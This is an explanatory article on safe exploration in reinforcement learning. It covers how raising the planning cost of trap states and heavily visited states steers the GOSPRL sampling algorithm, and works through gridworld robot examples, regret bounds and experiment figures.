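# Safe exploration by cost-shaping: penalising visits to trap states and over-sampled regions in reinforcement learning

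## What are safe exploration, trap states and over-sampling?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent starts with little or no information about the environment, so it has to try actions whose results it can't predict, which is called exploration. A bad action does little harm in a video game but can destroy a real helicopter. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn what it needs while doing less damage.

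Cost-shaping is a simple method that treats exploration as a series of journeys between states and adds a penalty for passing through some of them. The penalty can apply to states where a visit does harm and to states the agent has already visited often enough.

### A robot on nine cells

A small robot moves around a floor of nine square cells, arranged in three rows of three. It starts in the bottom left corner, and its charging point is in the bottom right corner. A puddle in the middle of the bottom row damages the motor a little at every visit. The robot can move up, down, left or right. Its wheels grip badly, so a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.

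Toy worlds like this are called gridworlds, and this one is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states (here, the nine cells), a set of actions (the four directions), transition probabilities p(s′|s,a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a) for each action in each state. For example, the robot might get +10 for reaching the charger and −5 for each step in the puddle. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, usually written π, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state.

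The −5 is a penalty, a negative reward in the task that the agent is learning. A cost in cost-shaping is an amount that the planner counts against visiting a cell when it works out where to explore. The same cell can have both a penalty and a cost, and they may differ in size and effect.

If the robot knew all the probabilities and rewards, it could compute the best policy without moving. Since it doesn't, it has to learn from samples. A good simulator could provide a sample of any action in any state. *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) calls this a sampling oracle. A robot on a real floor doesn't have one, so it has to drive to the top right corner to learn what happens there, and the states it passes through on the way also matter.

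### Journeys and what they cost

Driving there is a stochastic shortest path problem (SSP): reach a goal state at the lowest expected total cost when moves have random outcomes. Every step outside the goal has a cost c(s,a), and arrival ends the journey. For a policy π, a starting state s and a goal g, the expected total cost is

V^π(s→g) = E[c(s₁,a₁) + c(s₂,a₂) + … + c(s_τ,a_τ)],

where E stands for the average over the random outcomes and τ is the number of steps until the agent arrives. This τ is the hitting time, in full τ_π(s→g). It can be infinite, because some policies never arrive. An ordinary step costs 1, so if the planner charges nothing extra anywhere, the expected total cost is just the expected number of steps.

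On the nine cells, a successful move takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 steps on average. The straight route to the charger needs two moves, or 2.5 steps, and the way round the puddle (up, across twice, down) needs four moves, or 5 steps. A planner that assigns a cost of 1 to every step therefore sends the robot through the puddle. If the planner instead assigns a cost of 5 to each step the robot takes in the puddle, the straight route costs 1.25 + 5 × 1.25 = 7.5 and the detour still costs 5, so the robot goes round. This is a minimal example of cost-shaping, in which the planner may in general set any cost between 1 and some fixed ceiling, c̄.

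How hard an environment is to get around in has a standard measure too. For two states s and s′, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average:

D(s,s′) = min over π of E[τ_π(s→s′)].

The diameter D is the largest of these numbers over all pairs of different states. Opposite corners of the robot's floor are four moves apart, so D = 5. An MDP is communicating if the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy. An MDP with finitely many states is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

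The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it can't compute any of this exactly and must plan on incomplete data. The usual approach is optimism, which means planning as if the uncertain parts of the environment were as favourable as the data allow. Tarbouriech and colleagues put an interval around each observed frequency, wide after a few visits and narrow after many, and plan with the values inside the intervals that give the lowest cost of reaching the goal. Suppose the robot has tried twice to enter the centre cell and slipped both times. Two failures are too few to rule out a good success rate, so an optimistic planner keeps considering the route. The robot then either finds that the route is short or soon collects enough failures to show that it isn't. This optimism applies only to where moves lead, since the designer set the costs and the planner knows them.

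### What people mean by a trap

The word "trap" covers at least three different situations in this literature, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The puddle is the mildest trap. A visit does harm, but the robot then drives out, and ten visits do roughly ten times the harm of one. Tarbouriech and colleagues use "trap" in this sense, for a state with a large negative reward that the agent may seek to avoid. They also assume a communicating MDP, so every trap in their setting has an exit.

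If a robot exploring a floor falls down an open stairwell, no action can bring it back. The stairwell is an absorbing trap, or dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal or the rest of the environment. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) uses "trap" in a similar sense, for situations in which the agent can no longer achieve the best policy after a run of wrong actions. A single stairwell makes the diameter of the floor infinite, so any guarantee that assumes a finite diameter no longer applies.

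Large negative rewards are not a reliable sign of a dead end. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a helicopter that cannot recover on its own after a crash, but also that of skiers who take care not to descend into a valley with no lift back up. Nothing bad happens in the valley. The skier has merely lost access to everything outside it, and an agent that watched only for painful rewards would ski straight in. (Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment without dead ends "ergodic", where Tarbouriech and colleagues say "communicating" and keep "ergodic" for a stronger condition. Readers who go from one paper to the other should expect some confusion.)

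A transition can also be called "fatal" without leading to a trap state. García and Fernández describe work by Hans and colleagues that counts a transition as fatal when its reward falls below a chosen threshold, so the agent may still be able to carry on afterwards.

An irrecoverable state is harder to spot than a failure because nothing has gone wrong yet, though failure can no longer be avoided. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If it is in a walled lane 15 metres from a barrier, it will crash whatever it does, even though it is undamaged and has collected no penalty so far. A penalty for the crash alone can help a planner that looks far enough ahead to slow down in time, but it makes no difference once the car has reached this state.

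From here on, "trap" alone means a puddle, a state that gives a large negative reward but that the agent can leave, and "absorbing trap" means a dead end.

### Over-sampling

The two reasons to steer an agent away from a state are that visiting it causes harm and that the agent has already visited it enough. The sampling requirement b(s) defines "enough" as the number of visits to state s that the learner requires, and B is the sum of b(s) over all states. If N(s) is the number of visits so far, state s is under-sampled while N(s) is below b(s), and every visit beyond b(s) is over-sampling.

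Suppose the robot needs ten visits to each cell, so B = 90. The centre cell lies on many of the shortest routes between the others, so it may well have forty visits by the time the last corner reaches ten. Thirty of those visits are over-sampling. If b(s) were 100 for the centre, forty visits would be too few. Over-sampling always depends on what somebody wanted to know, and a good requirement need not be uniform. When the aim is to estimate the transition probabilities, Tarbouriech and colleagues ask for more samples where the outcomes look noisier. Exploration is then even when each state's share of the visits is close to b(s)/B, and these shares may be far from equal.

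The most obvious harm is wasted steps. García and Fernández criticise random exploration for spending a great deal of time in regions that don't matter for the task. On a physical machine, the steps also cause wear. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists machine wear and maintenance among the costs a manufacturer might want to limit.

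Over-sampling also makes the robot's data less useful. The error in an estimated probability shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of visits, so going from ten visits to forty halves it, and halving it again takes 160 in total. If the robot has a fixed number of steps, extra visits to the centre leave fewer for a corner where a handful of visits would have taught it far more. Its map is then less accurate at the edges of the floor than in the middle.

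Some over-sampling is unavoidable. If a wall with a single doorway divides the floor, a robot that needs samples from both sides will keep going through the doorway, whatever the costs. Extra visits are wasteful only where the robot could have taken another route that was no longer. The basic form of GOSPRL, the exploration algorithm of Tarbouriech and colleagues, does nothing to limit over-sampling. It takes the fastest route it can find to the nearest under-sampled state, regardless of how often it has crossed the cells in between.

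### Bonuses and potentials

Cost-shaping is easy to mistake for one of two older techniques that also add numbers to an MDP to change how an agent behaves.

Exploration bonuses reward the agent for going where it has seldom been. In the R-max algorithm, as Moldovan and Abbeel describe it, every transition that the agent doesn't yet know well earns a bonus as large as the largest reward in the MDP. The bonus is the same for a puddle and a dry cell if the robot has visited neither. It also disappears once the agent knows the state, while a designer can keep the higher cost on the puddle for the entire run. A positive bonus at every step may also give the agent a reason to take longer than necessary, which a cost of at least 1 per step never does.

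Potential-based reward shaping is closer in name and further away in purpose. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell set it out in 1999. The designer picks a number Φ(s), the potential, for every state, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding these terms leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. This is because the terms cancel along any path, since whatever the agent gains or loses on entering a state is reversed when it leaves. Only the potentials at the two ends of the path remain, and those don't depend on the route.

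In the puddle example, potential-based shaping with γ = 1 could use a potential of −4 in the puddle and 0 everywhere else. The robot then receives a penalty of 4 when it enters the puddle and gets 4 back when it leaves. The straight route still has a cost of 2.5 steps, against 5 for the detour, so the robot still drives through the water. This suits a designer who wants to give hints that speed up learning without altering the task, but it doesn't keep the motor dry. Cost-shaping gives no refund, because the designer wants the route to change.

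In the scheme of Tarbouriech and colleagues, the costs change the agent's route only while it collects samples. A separate algorithm then uses the samples to compute the policy for the actual task, with the task's own rewards and penalties, so the finished policy need not follow the changed route.

### Harm while learning and harm afterwards

There are two totals to track, visits during training and visits afterwards. One robot might drive through the puddle 300 times during training and never again. Another might avoid it throughout training and then drive through it once a day for years because its finished policy is bad. Which is worse depends partly on where the training takes place, since in a simulator the 300 visits damage nothing.

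*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) distinguishes the violations that accumulate during training from those expected of the final policy. Good results are much easier to get for the final policy. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, most theoretical results guarantee only that the final policy can respect the constraints. Guarantees that hold throughout learning typically need extra assumptions, such as the availability of a safe starting policy.

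Scoring only final performance can hide whether an agent learned safely. García and Fernández discuss a 2009 helicopter-hovering contest that counted only performance after the learning phase. The winning team started with copies of error-free teacher policies, which also reduced crashes during learning, although the scoring did not require this. Cost-shaping addresses safety during the learning phase.

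The surveys disagree about how much of this a method must handle to count as safe. García and Fernández (2015) define safe reinforcement learning as maximising expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance "and/or respect safety constraints during the learning and/or deployment processes". The two uses of "and/or" make this definition very broad. Kushwaha and colleagues, who build on constrained MDPs (where the agent maximises reward while keeping expected harm under a stated budget), require the constraints to hold during both training and deployment. A method whose agent behaves well only after it has finished learning would therefore meet the 2015 definition but not the newer one.

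Sources differ more on safe exploration. García and Fernández place it among methods that change how the agent explores, to avoid actions that can lead to undesirable or catastrophic situations. Their earlier paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, addresses how to avoid damage from exploration "or at least minimize" it. Moldovan and Abbeel want the agent to be able to return to its starting state whenever someone calls off the experiment, with at least a probability that the user has chosen. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the aim as preventing the agent from *ever* taking an action that could lead to catastrophe.

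Cost-shaping fits the older, looser wording but cannot meet the strict one, because an agent can still choose to incur a cost. If the robot's detour grows from 5 steps to 10 and the puddle's cost stays at 5 per step, the lowest-cost plan is again the straight path through the water, with a total of 7.5.

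## How does a higher cost steer an exploring agent away from a trap?

The robot on the nine cells could compare its two routes because it had the success rate of each move. An exploring agent has to plan before it has that information, and plan again for every sample it still lacks. GOSPRL (Goal-based Optimistic Sampling Procedure for Reinforcement Learning) divides this work into trips, each with its own shortest path problem. A higher cost on a trap changes the route the agent plans for each trip.

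Tarbouriech and colleagues combine GOSPRL with a second algorithm to form a complete learning system. The second can be any algorithm that would normally call a simulator and that sets the number of samples, b(s,a), needed for each action in each state. GOSPRL then collects those samples as fast as it can. The numbers may change as the data comes in, provided that none grows without limit.

### One trip, step by step

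Before each trip, GOSPRL compares its counts with the sampling requirements and makes every under-sampled state a goal. Goal states have a cost of 0, and every other state has a cost of 1 per step.

The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost of reaching any of the goals. It uses value iteration, a method that starts with v(s) = 0 for every state and then repeatedly replaces the number at each state outside the goals:

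v(s) ← min over a of { c(s,a) + min over p̃ of Σ p̃(s′|s,a) v(s′) }.

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. After enough rounds, v(s) settles at the planner's estimate of the cost of getting from s to a goal. The outer minimum selects the action with the lowest estimated cost. The inner minimum makes that estimate optimistic by using the transition probabilities p̃, among those the intervals allow, that give the lowest cost.

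The agent follows the resulting policy until it reaches a goal. There it takes one of the actions it still needs to sample, adds the outcome to its data and starts the next trip. Since every under-sampled state is a goal, an agent that slips towards a different goal can head for that one instead. Tarbouriech and colleagues found that a version aiming at one randomly chosen under-sampled state took longer to collect its samples.

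An optimistic policy can also get stuck. Suppose the robot has pushed against a locked door five times on earlier trips, and the intervals still allow for the door to open now and then. The plan with the lowest estimated cost may be to keep pushing. GOSPRL ends a trip as soon as the agent has tried some action in some state more often on this trip than on all earlier trips together, so the sixth push on this trip ends it. If the robot had never touched the door before, the second push would end the trip. The planner then recomputes the policy with the new data. Each interruption requires the count to double, so a thousand pushes at the same door can cause only about ten interruptions.

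Cost-shaping changes only the cost c(s,a). The designer raises the trap's cost from 1 to a larger number, at most c̄, and value iteration carries the increase backwards along every route that leads through the trap. The designer can also raise the cost of one dangerous action and leave the state's other actions at 1, or let a state's cost rise with the number of visits.

### How long the sampling takes

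With S states and A actions, the number of steps GOSPRL needs is, with high probability, at most of the order

Õ(BD + D^{3/2}S²A),

where the tilde hides constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes a communicating MDP (a variant called GOSPRL-L gives up on states that are too hard to reach).

The BD term accounts for the trips themselves. The agent makes at most B successful trips, because each one delivers a sample it needed, and the best policy for a trip takes at most D steps on average. The D^{3/2}S²A term accounts for learning the map, which the agent does once, however many samples it collects afterwards. For the nine-cell robot, with ten visits to each cell, BD is 90 × 5 = 450, while D^{3/2}S²A is about 3,600. If we ignore the hidden constants, which makes the comparison very rough, the map-learning term is larger until the robot wants more than about 720 samples.

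The proof measures the agent's regret, which is the difference between the number of steps it takes and the expected number under the best policy for each trip. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) bounded this regret in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* for an agent that repeatedly travels to the same goal. Tarbouriech and colleagues extended the analysis to goals that change between trips, which works because the agent knows its starting point and goals at the start of each trip. The regret is Õ(DS√(AB) + D^{3/2}S²A). The square-root term never exceeds the larger of BD and D^{3/2}S²A, so it can be left out of the final bound.

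A more precise version of the theorem replaces BD with the sum of D_s·b(s) over all states, where D_s is the expected number of steps to s from the state farthest from it. A sample from a cell in the middle of the floor then adds less to the bound than a sample from a corner. For some MDPs, no algorithm can improve on this sum by more than a constant factor.

In most environments, the agent needs far fewer steps than the bound BD. Tarbouriech and colleagues tested GOSPRL in three small worlds, asking for ten samples of every action in every state. They gave it the true transition probabilities so that it didn't have to learn them. In a 6-state chain, BD was 1,766.7, but the agent finished in 249.9 steps on average. In a 24-state corridor, BD was 24,375.6 and the agent averaged 3,156.5 steps. In a four-room floor with 43 states, BD was 27,399.7 and the average was 3,342.5. The bound was therefore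 seven to eight times the average number of steps. This gap arises because the agent is seldom as far as D steps from the nearest state it still needs to sample. In a corridor where each cell needs one sample, for example, it can collect one at every step.

### What the cost ceiling does to the bound

Tarbouriech and colleagues state that costs between 1 and c̄ multiply the bound by a constant factor of c̄. The fastest policy takes at most D expected steps per trip, and each step costs at most c̄, so its expected cost is at most c̄D. The policy with the lowest expected cost costs no more than that. Because every step costs at least 1, that policy's expected number of steps is also at most c̄D per trip, and at most c̄BD over B trips.

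That settles the matter for an agent that knows the map. An agent that is still learning also has regret, and here the factor is a little worse. The theorem of Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues covers costs between some smallest value c_min and 1, so a designer who wants to apply it must first divide all costs by c̄. The smallest cost is then 1/c̄. One part of their regret bound grows with 1/√c_min, which is now √c̄. Multiplying the whole result by c̄ again, to return to the original costs, gives

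Õ(c̄·BD + c̄^{3/2}·D^{3/2}S²A).

This substitution is simple algebra, not a published theorem. It increases the part of the bound that grows with the number of samples by exactly a factor of c̄, and the part that allows for learning the map by more. With c̄ = 10, the trips take at most 10 times as long and the learning at most about 32 times as long. The detour below stays far under these limits.

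Later work on shortest path problems has tightened the learning part. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path*, reduced the part of the regret that grows with the number of episodes by a factor of √S, to the best rate any algorithm can achieve. Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Shortest Path*, reached the same rate with an algorithm called EB-SSP, whose bound contains the smallest cost only inside logarithms. If this result carried over to GOSPRL's trips, the extra √c̄ would disappear and D^{3/2}S²A would shrink to DS²A, from about 3,600 to about 1,600 for the nine-cell robot.

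The first obstacle is that the EB-SSP theorem concerns a single fixed goal, so extending it to changing goals would need a new proof. The second is that the better term requires the agent to know B⋆, the expected cost of the best policy from the worst starting state, in advance. If the agent doesn't know B⋆, Tarbouriech, Du and colleagues have to add a term of order B⋆³S³A, which after the same rescaling is D³S³A, or more than 360,000 for the robot. An estimate of the diameter would help, but getting one also takes steps. *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* (2021) uses GOSPRL as a first stage for this purpose, and needs about D³S²A steps to estimate the diameter, as seen from the starting state, to within a factor of two.

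None of these improvements reduces BD, because faster learning does not shorten the trips. Reducing BD requires an algorithm that does not prepare for the worst possible map. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) presents one, called CovGame, for agents that return to a fixed starting state after every H steps. If a policy takes action a in state s at step h in a share ρ of episodes, collecting b samples of that action takes about b/ρ episodes. The hardest requirement for a policy is the one with the largest b/ρ. The smallest value of this maximum over all policies is a lower limit, up to a factor close to 1, on the number of episodes any algorithm needs. CovGame comes near this limit.

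In a corridor of five cells, with episodes of five moves, an agent can collect one sample of "move right" from each cell in a single episode. The limit of Al-Marjani and colleagues is 1, while the sum that corresponds to GOSPRL's bound is 5, because it counts a separate journey for each sample. They therefore describe GOSPRL's complexity as a looser upper bound than their own. However, this comparison concerns only speed. CovGame minimises the number of episodes, so it treats a plan that runs through a trap the same as an equally fast plan that avoids it.

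Two other extensions do not change the cost of a trip. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Autonomous Exploration and Multi-Goal Stochastic Shortest Path*, Cai, Ma and Du (2022) use "multi-goal" to mean learning a good route to each of many goals, whereas a GOSPRL trip ends at the first goal the agent reaches. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Learning Linear Mixture Stochastic Shortest Path* (2024) replaces the table of transition probabilities with a linear mixture model. Such models could matter for environments too large for GOSPRL's table of counts, but Tarbouriech and colleagues point out that in those environments one first has to redefine what it means to reach a particular state.

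### The cost at which the agent changes its route

The factor c̄ limits the time that cost-shaping can waste, but it doesn't determine which cost will keep the agent out of the trap. That depends on the length of the alternative.

Suppose a direct route to the goal takes three ordinary steps and one step in the trap, while a safe detour takes nine ordinary steps. Each ordinary step costs 1, and every move succeeds. If the step in the trap costs c̄, the direct route costs 3 + c̄ and the detour costs 9, so the agent switches to the detour when c̄ rises above 6.

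| Cost of the trap | Direct route | Detour | Steps in 100 trips | Trap visits in 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 400 | 100 |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | 400 | 100 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 900 | 0 |
| 70 | 73 | 9 | 900 | 0 |

A designer who sets the cost to 5 sees no effect and may conclude that the method doesn't work. At 7, the agent stops visiting the trap and its trips take 2.25 times as long. Raising the cost from 7 to 70 has no further effect on a map the agent already knows, and only increases the allowance for learning in the bound.

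Slips make the trap's cost harder to choose. Suppose the trap costs 7 and the agent sets out on the detour, but a slip pushes it one step along the direct route. Turning back would cost 10, one for the step to the start and nine for the detour. Carrying on through the trap costs 1 + 7 + 1 = 9, so the agent carries on. It would turn back only if the trap cost more than 8. The threshold depends on where the agent stands, so a cost just high enough for the starting state can be too low one cell further on.

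When an agent has goals on both sides of a trap, the cost also affects the order in which it visits them. For example, a robot may need samples from two rooms joined by a doorway with a puddle in it. If entering the puddle costs 1, the nearest under-sampled cell may often be in the other room, so the robot may drive through the puddle repeatedly. If the puddle costs more than the longest trip within a room, the robot finishes sampling the room it is in before it crosses, which can reduce many crossings to one.

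### How many visits remain

The same comparison of totals gives a general limit on trap visits. It follows from the definitions and is not a published result.

Every step of a trip costs 1, and a step in the trap costs a further c̄ − 1. The expected cost of a policy is therefore

expected steps + (c̄ − 1) × expected trap visits.

Let the shortest route take d expected steps and let some trap-free route take L. The trap-free route costs L, so the cheapest policy costs at most L. Like any other policy, it needs at least d steps. That leaves at most L − d for the trap, and

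expected trap visits per trip ≤ (L − d)/(c̄ − 1).

In the example, d is 4 and L is 9. At c̄ = 5 the limit is 1.25 visits, which permits the one visit that occurs. At c̄ = 7 the limit is 0.83, so in a world without slips the agent cannot visit the trap at all.

If slips cause an average of n unavoidable visits per trip even on the detour, the detour costs L + (c̄ − 1)n, and the limit becomes (L − d)/(c̄ − 1) + n. Raising the cost cannot bring this limit below n. For a lower limit, the designer needs a wider detour, which has a larger L and a smaller n.

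The limit also gives a rule for choosing the cost. Setting c̄ = 1 + (L − d)/v guarantees at most v trap visits per trip beyond the unavoidable ones. With L − d = 5 and v = 0.1, the cost is 51, and halving v roughly doubles it. If the agent knows the map, raising the cost never leads to more trap visits. Each route's total cost rises in proportion to its trap visits, so the lowest-cost route can only change to one with fewer.

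The inequality also implies that, when a trap-free route exists, the lowest-cost policy takes at most L expected steps, whatever the value of c̄. In the example, the detour is only 2.25 times as long as the direct route, so a cost of 70 cannot make the trip 70 times longer. The factor c̄ in the theorem covers cases where no such detour exists or its length is unknown.

All of this assumes that the planner knows where moves lead. A learning agent makes additional visits to the puddle, partly because it plans optimistically. Before the robot has tried a move, GOSPRL's intervals allow any outcome, including a jump straight to the goal. The planner therefore treats a move that actually ends in the puddle as a way to reach the goal at a cost of 1. Raising the puddle's cost makes no difference at this stage, because the planner doesn't yet expect the robot to land there.

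The robot may need many tries to correct this. With nine states, four actions and a 10% chance of error, Tarbouriech and colleagues' formula for the intervals still allows for the possibility that a move jumps to the goal, even after it has ended in the puddle on all 64 tries. The robot won't necessarily make all 64, since other moves may look just as good. But this part of the harm does not shrink as c̄ grows, and a designer who already knows which moves lead into the trap would do better to give the planner that information than to raise the cost.

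### The trap-state experiment

Tarbouriech and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld with one trap, which lies on the shortest route from the start to a target cell. Each move fails with probability 0.1, sending the agent in one of the other three directions at random. The agent needed ten samples of each of the four actions at the target and none anywhere else. The target sends the agent back to the start each time, so 40 samples meant about 40 trips. They ran ordinary GOSPRL and the same algorithm with a cost of 10 on the trap, averaging the results over 30 runs.

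| | Ordinary GOSPRL | Trap at cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to collect all samples | 253.1 | 520.0 |
| Visits to the trap | 44.6 | 4.7 |

The higher cost cut visits to the trap by 89% but made the sampling take about twice as long. Ordinary GOSPRL took 6.3 steps and visited the trap 1.1 times per trip. (The number of visits can exceed one because a failed move may keep the agent in the trap or return it there.) With the higher cost, it took 13 steps and visited the trap 0.12 times per trip.

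The cautious agent made 266.9 extra steps to avoid 39.9 visits to the trap, or about 6.7 steps per visit avoided. Each visit to a trap of cost c adds c − 1 to the total, so the two agents' totals would be equal when c is about 7.7. At a cost of 5, the average total is about 432 for ordinary GOSPRL and 539 for the cautious agent, so the short route would still have the lower total. At a cost of 10, the totals are about 655 and 562, so the detour would have the lower total. This estimate is rough because the averages include steps and visits from when the agent was still learning, and because some third route might have the lowest total at costs between 1 and 10.

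These averages also show how loose the limit on trap visits can be. If we use 6.3 for d, 13 for L and 0.12 for n, the limit is about 0.86 visits per trip, or 34 over the whole run, but the agent made fewer than five. The limit is this loose because it has to hold even for a policy that is as fast as the shortest route and costs no more than the detour, and such a policy may not exist in this gridworld.

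Slips alone could explain the remaining visits. Each step next to the trap has a 1/30 chance of ending in it, so three or four such steps per trip would produce about 4.7 visits in 40 trips. Some of the visits probably came from learning, but the averages don't separate those from slips.

Tarbouriech and colleagues shrank the confidence intervals to a tenth of their width in all their experiments to speed up learning. On the nine-cell floor, the same change would reduce the 64 tries calculated above to 4. With full-width intervals, the agent would probably have entered the trap more often before it learned to avoid it, and the guarantee on the number of steps applies to those full-width intervals.

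The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism works as described, at least in a small world with a single trap and a detour. We can infer little from it about how much harm the method would prevent elsewhere, because the drop from 44.6 to 4.7 depends on a target that sends the agent past the same trap 40 times. The comparison also includes only one cost above 1, so it can't show how high the cost must be before the agent changes its route.

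### What the designer has to know beforehand

In the experiment, the trap had a sampling requirement of zero. This matters because GOSPRL treats every under-sampled state as a goal, and goals have zero cost. If the puddle's sampling requirement were ten, the planner would send the robot there until it had collected ten samples, and the puddle's cost would apply only from the eleventh visit.

A designer can easily set requirements of this kind by accident. To search the whole floor for a hidden reward, a designer will ask for at least one sample of every action in every cell, including traps. The formula that Tarbouriech and colleagues use for estimating transition probabilities also requires a minimum number of samples everywhere. For the nine-cell robot, with a permitted total error of 0.5 in the probabilities of each move and a 10% chance of failure, that minimum is more than 5,000 samples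 of each action, even in the puddle. In their experiments, they scaled the requirements down to a hundredth. The designer has to set the trap's requirement to zero by hand and accept that the agent will learn little about what happens there.

The designer also has to know where the trap is, because an unmarked trap costs 1 like any other cell. Since costs can differ between trips, the designer could have the agent raise a state's cost after its first large negative reward there. That may be good enough for a puddle, since the robot gets wet once and then plans around it.

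## Does penalising well-sampled states make exploration more even?

A designer who knows where the puddle is can raise its cost and leave every other cell at 1. Over-sampling needs a different kind of cost, because nobody knows in advance which cells the robot will cross too often. Tarbouriech and colleagues suggest letting a state's cost rise as its visits accumulate. A standard optimisation method gives the idea some support, but they don't prove that it works or report any experiments on it.

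### How much GOSPRL over-samples

GOSPRL plans each trip without regard to how often the agent has crossed the states on the way. Tarbouriech and colleagues acknowledge that this may over-sample some areas, but they think it also makes the algorithm fast, because it can concentrate on the samples still missing.

We can work out the amount of over-sampling from figures they report for another purpose. When the agent has met every requirement, each of its steps was either one of the B samples it needed or an extra one. Total over-sampling is therefore the number of steps minus B. In the three small worlds where the agent needed ten samples of every action and had the true transition probabilities, this gives:

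| World | Samples needed | Average steps | Over-sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-state chain | 120 | 249.9 | 129.9 (52%) |
| 24-state corridor | 960 | 3,156.5 | 2,196.5 (70%) |
| 43-state four-room floor | 1,720 | 3,342.5 | 1,622.5 (49%) |

To find out how many of these extra visits are unavoidable, a planner would have to plan the entire run at once and track how many more visits each state needs. For the nine-cell robot with ten required visits per cell, each cell can need zero to ten more, which gives 11⁹ (about 2.4 billion) combinations for each position of the robot. GOSPRL avoids this by planning one trip at a time, so its order of trips may not be the best.

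The subtraction also shows that cost-shaping can increase total over-sampling. This happens when a penalty sends the agent off the fastest route, making that trip longer, and the whole run gets longer too. The extra visits may still be more useful if they are spread out, since a 17th visit to a state reduces the error in its estimates by about 3%, while a 41st reduces it by about 1.2%.

### A cost that follows the visit count

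Tarbouriech and colleagues propose in an informal claim (Claim 1) that, to even out the samples, the cost of state s on each trip should scale as φ(N(s)), where N(s) is the number of visits so far and φ is a non-decreasing function. The designer clips or rescales the result to lie between 1 and the ceiling c̄. These costs only affect states that already have enough samples, since the others are goals.

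The argument for the claim starts from the target shares b(s)/B. Let d(s) be the share of visits that state s has actually received. Two common ways to measure how far these shares are from their targets are the squared error,

L₁ = ½ Σ (b(s)/B − d(s))²,

and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

L₂ = Σ d(s) log[ d(s) / (b(s)/B) ].

For each state, the gradient of each measure is the rate at which the measure changes as the state's share of visits, d(s), grows. This rate is d(s) − b(s)/B for the squared error and log d(s) + 1 − log(b(s)/B) for the KL divergence. Both rates increase with d(s), and therefore with the number of visits to the state.

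The other half of the argument concerns the trip itself. A shortest path problem can be written as a linear program, an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Its variables are the occupation measures λ(s,a), the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s during the trip. The program is to minimise

Σ c(s,a) λ(s,a)

subject to rules that work like those for water in pipes. No λ(s,a) is negative. The agent leaves every state as often as it enters, except that it leaves the start once more than it enters and enters the goal exactly once. The solution gives the policy directly, since the best action in a state is the one with a positive λ.

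The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, minimises a curved function, such as L₁ or L₂, by solving a series of linear problems. At the current point d, it computes the gradient, finds the allowed λ that minimises Σ gradient(s) × λ(s,a), and moves part of the way there. This linear problem has the same form as the program for a trip, with the gradient as the cost. The agent then takes the trip, its visit counts change, and the next trip uses a new gradient. Tarbouriech and colleagues conclude that costs should rise with visits.

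### Four rooms

Suppose a building has a hall, a kitchen, a pantry and a study, and the robot needs ten samples from each. It has visited the hall 40 times, the kitchen 20, the pantry 16 and the study 4, so the study is the only goal left. The robot can reach the study from the front door, which we leave out of the counts, with one step through the hall or two steps through the kitchen and pantry.

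The target share is 10/40 = 0.25 for every room, and the actual shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. The squared-error gradient is 0.25 for the hall, 0 for the kitchen and −0.05 for the pantry. Rescaling these three values to the range 1 to 5 gives costs of 5 for the hall, 1.67 for the kitchen and 1 for the pantry. The route through the kitchen and pantry costs 2.67, so the robot takes it instead of the hall.

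The robot must visit the study six more times. If we ignore its return to the door, six trips through the hall leave the three other rooms with 52 extra visits, 36 of them in the hall. Six trips through the kitchen and pantry leave 58 extra visits, but only 30 in the hall. The second route makes the visits more even but adds six to the total.

This result depends on the rule that sets costs from visit counts, which Claim 1 leaves to the designer. Every rule in the table below keeps costs between 1 and 5 and never lowers them as visits rise.

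| Rule | Hall | Kitchen | Pantry | Kitchen + pantry | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-error gradient, rescaled over the three rooms | 5 | 1.67 | 1 | 2.67 | kitchen and pantry |
| Squared-error gradient, rescaled with the study included | 5 | 2.78 | 2.33 | 5.11 | hall |
| KL gradient, rescaled over the three rooms | 5 | 1.97 | 1 | 2.97 | kitchen and pantry |
| KL gradient, clipped | 1.69 | 1 | 1 | 2 | hall |
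| N(s)/b(s), clipped | 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | kitchen and pantry |

Clipping the squared-error gradient would have no effect in any building, because this gradient never exceeds 1 and every cost would become exactly 1.

The rules disagree because the Frank-Wolfe argument only partly applies to trips. Shares of visits always add up to 1, so adding a constant to every component of the gradient doesn't change which distribution is best. But trips vary in length, so adding a positive constant to every cost makes longer routes less attractive. A shortest path problem needs positive costs and the gradient can be negative, so the designer has to add a constant, and its size partly determines how long a detour the robot will accept.

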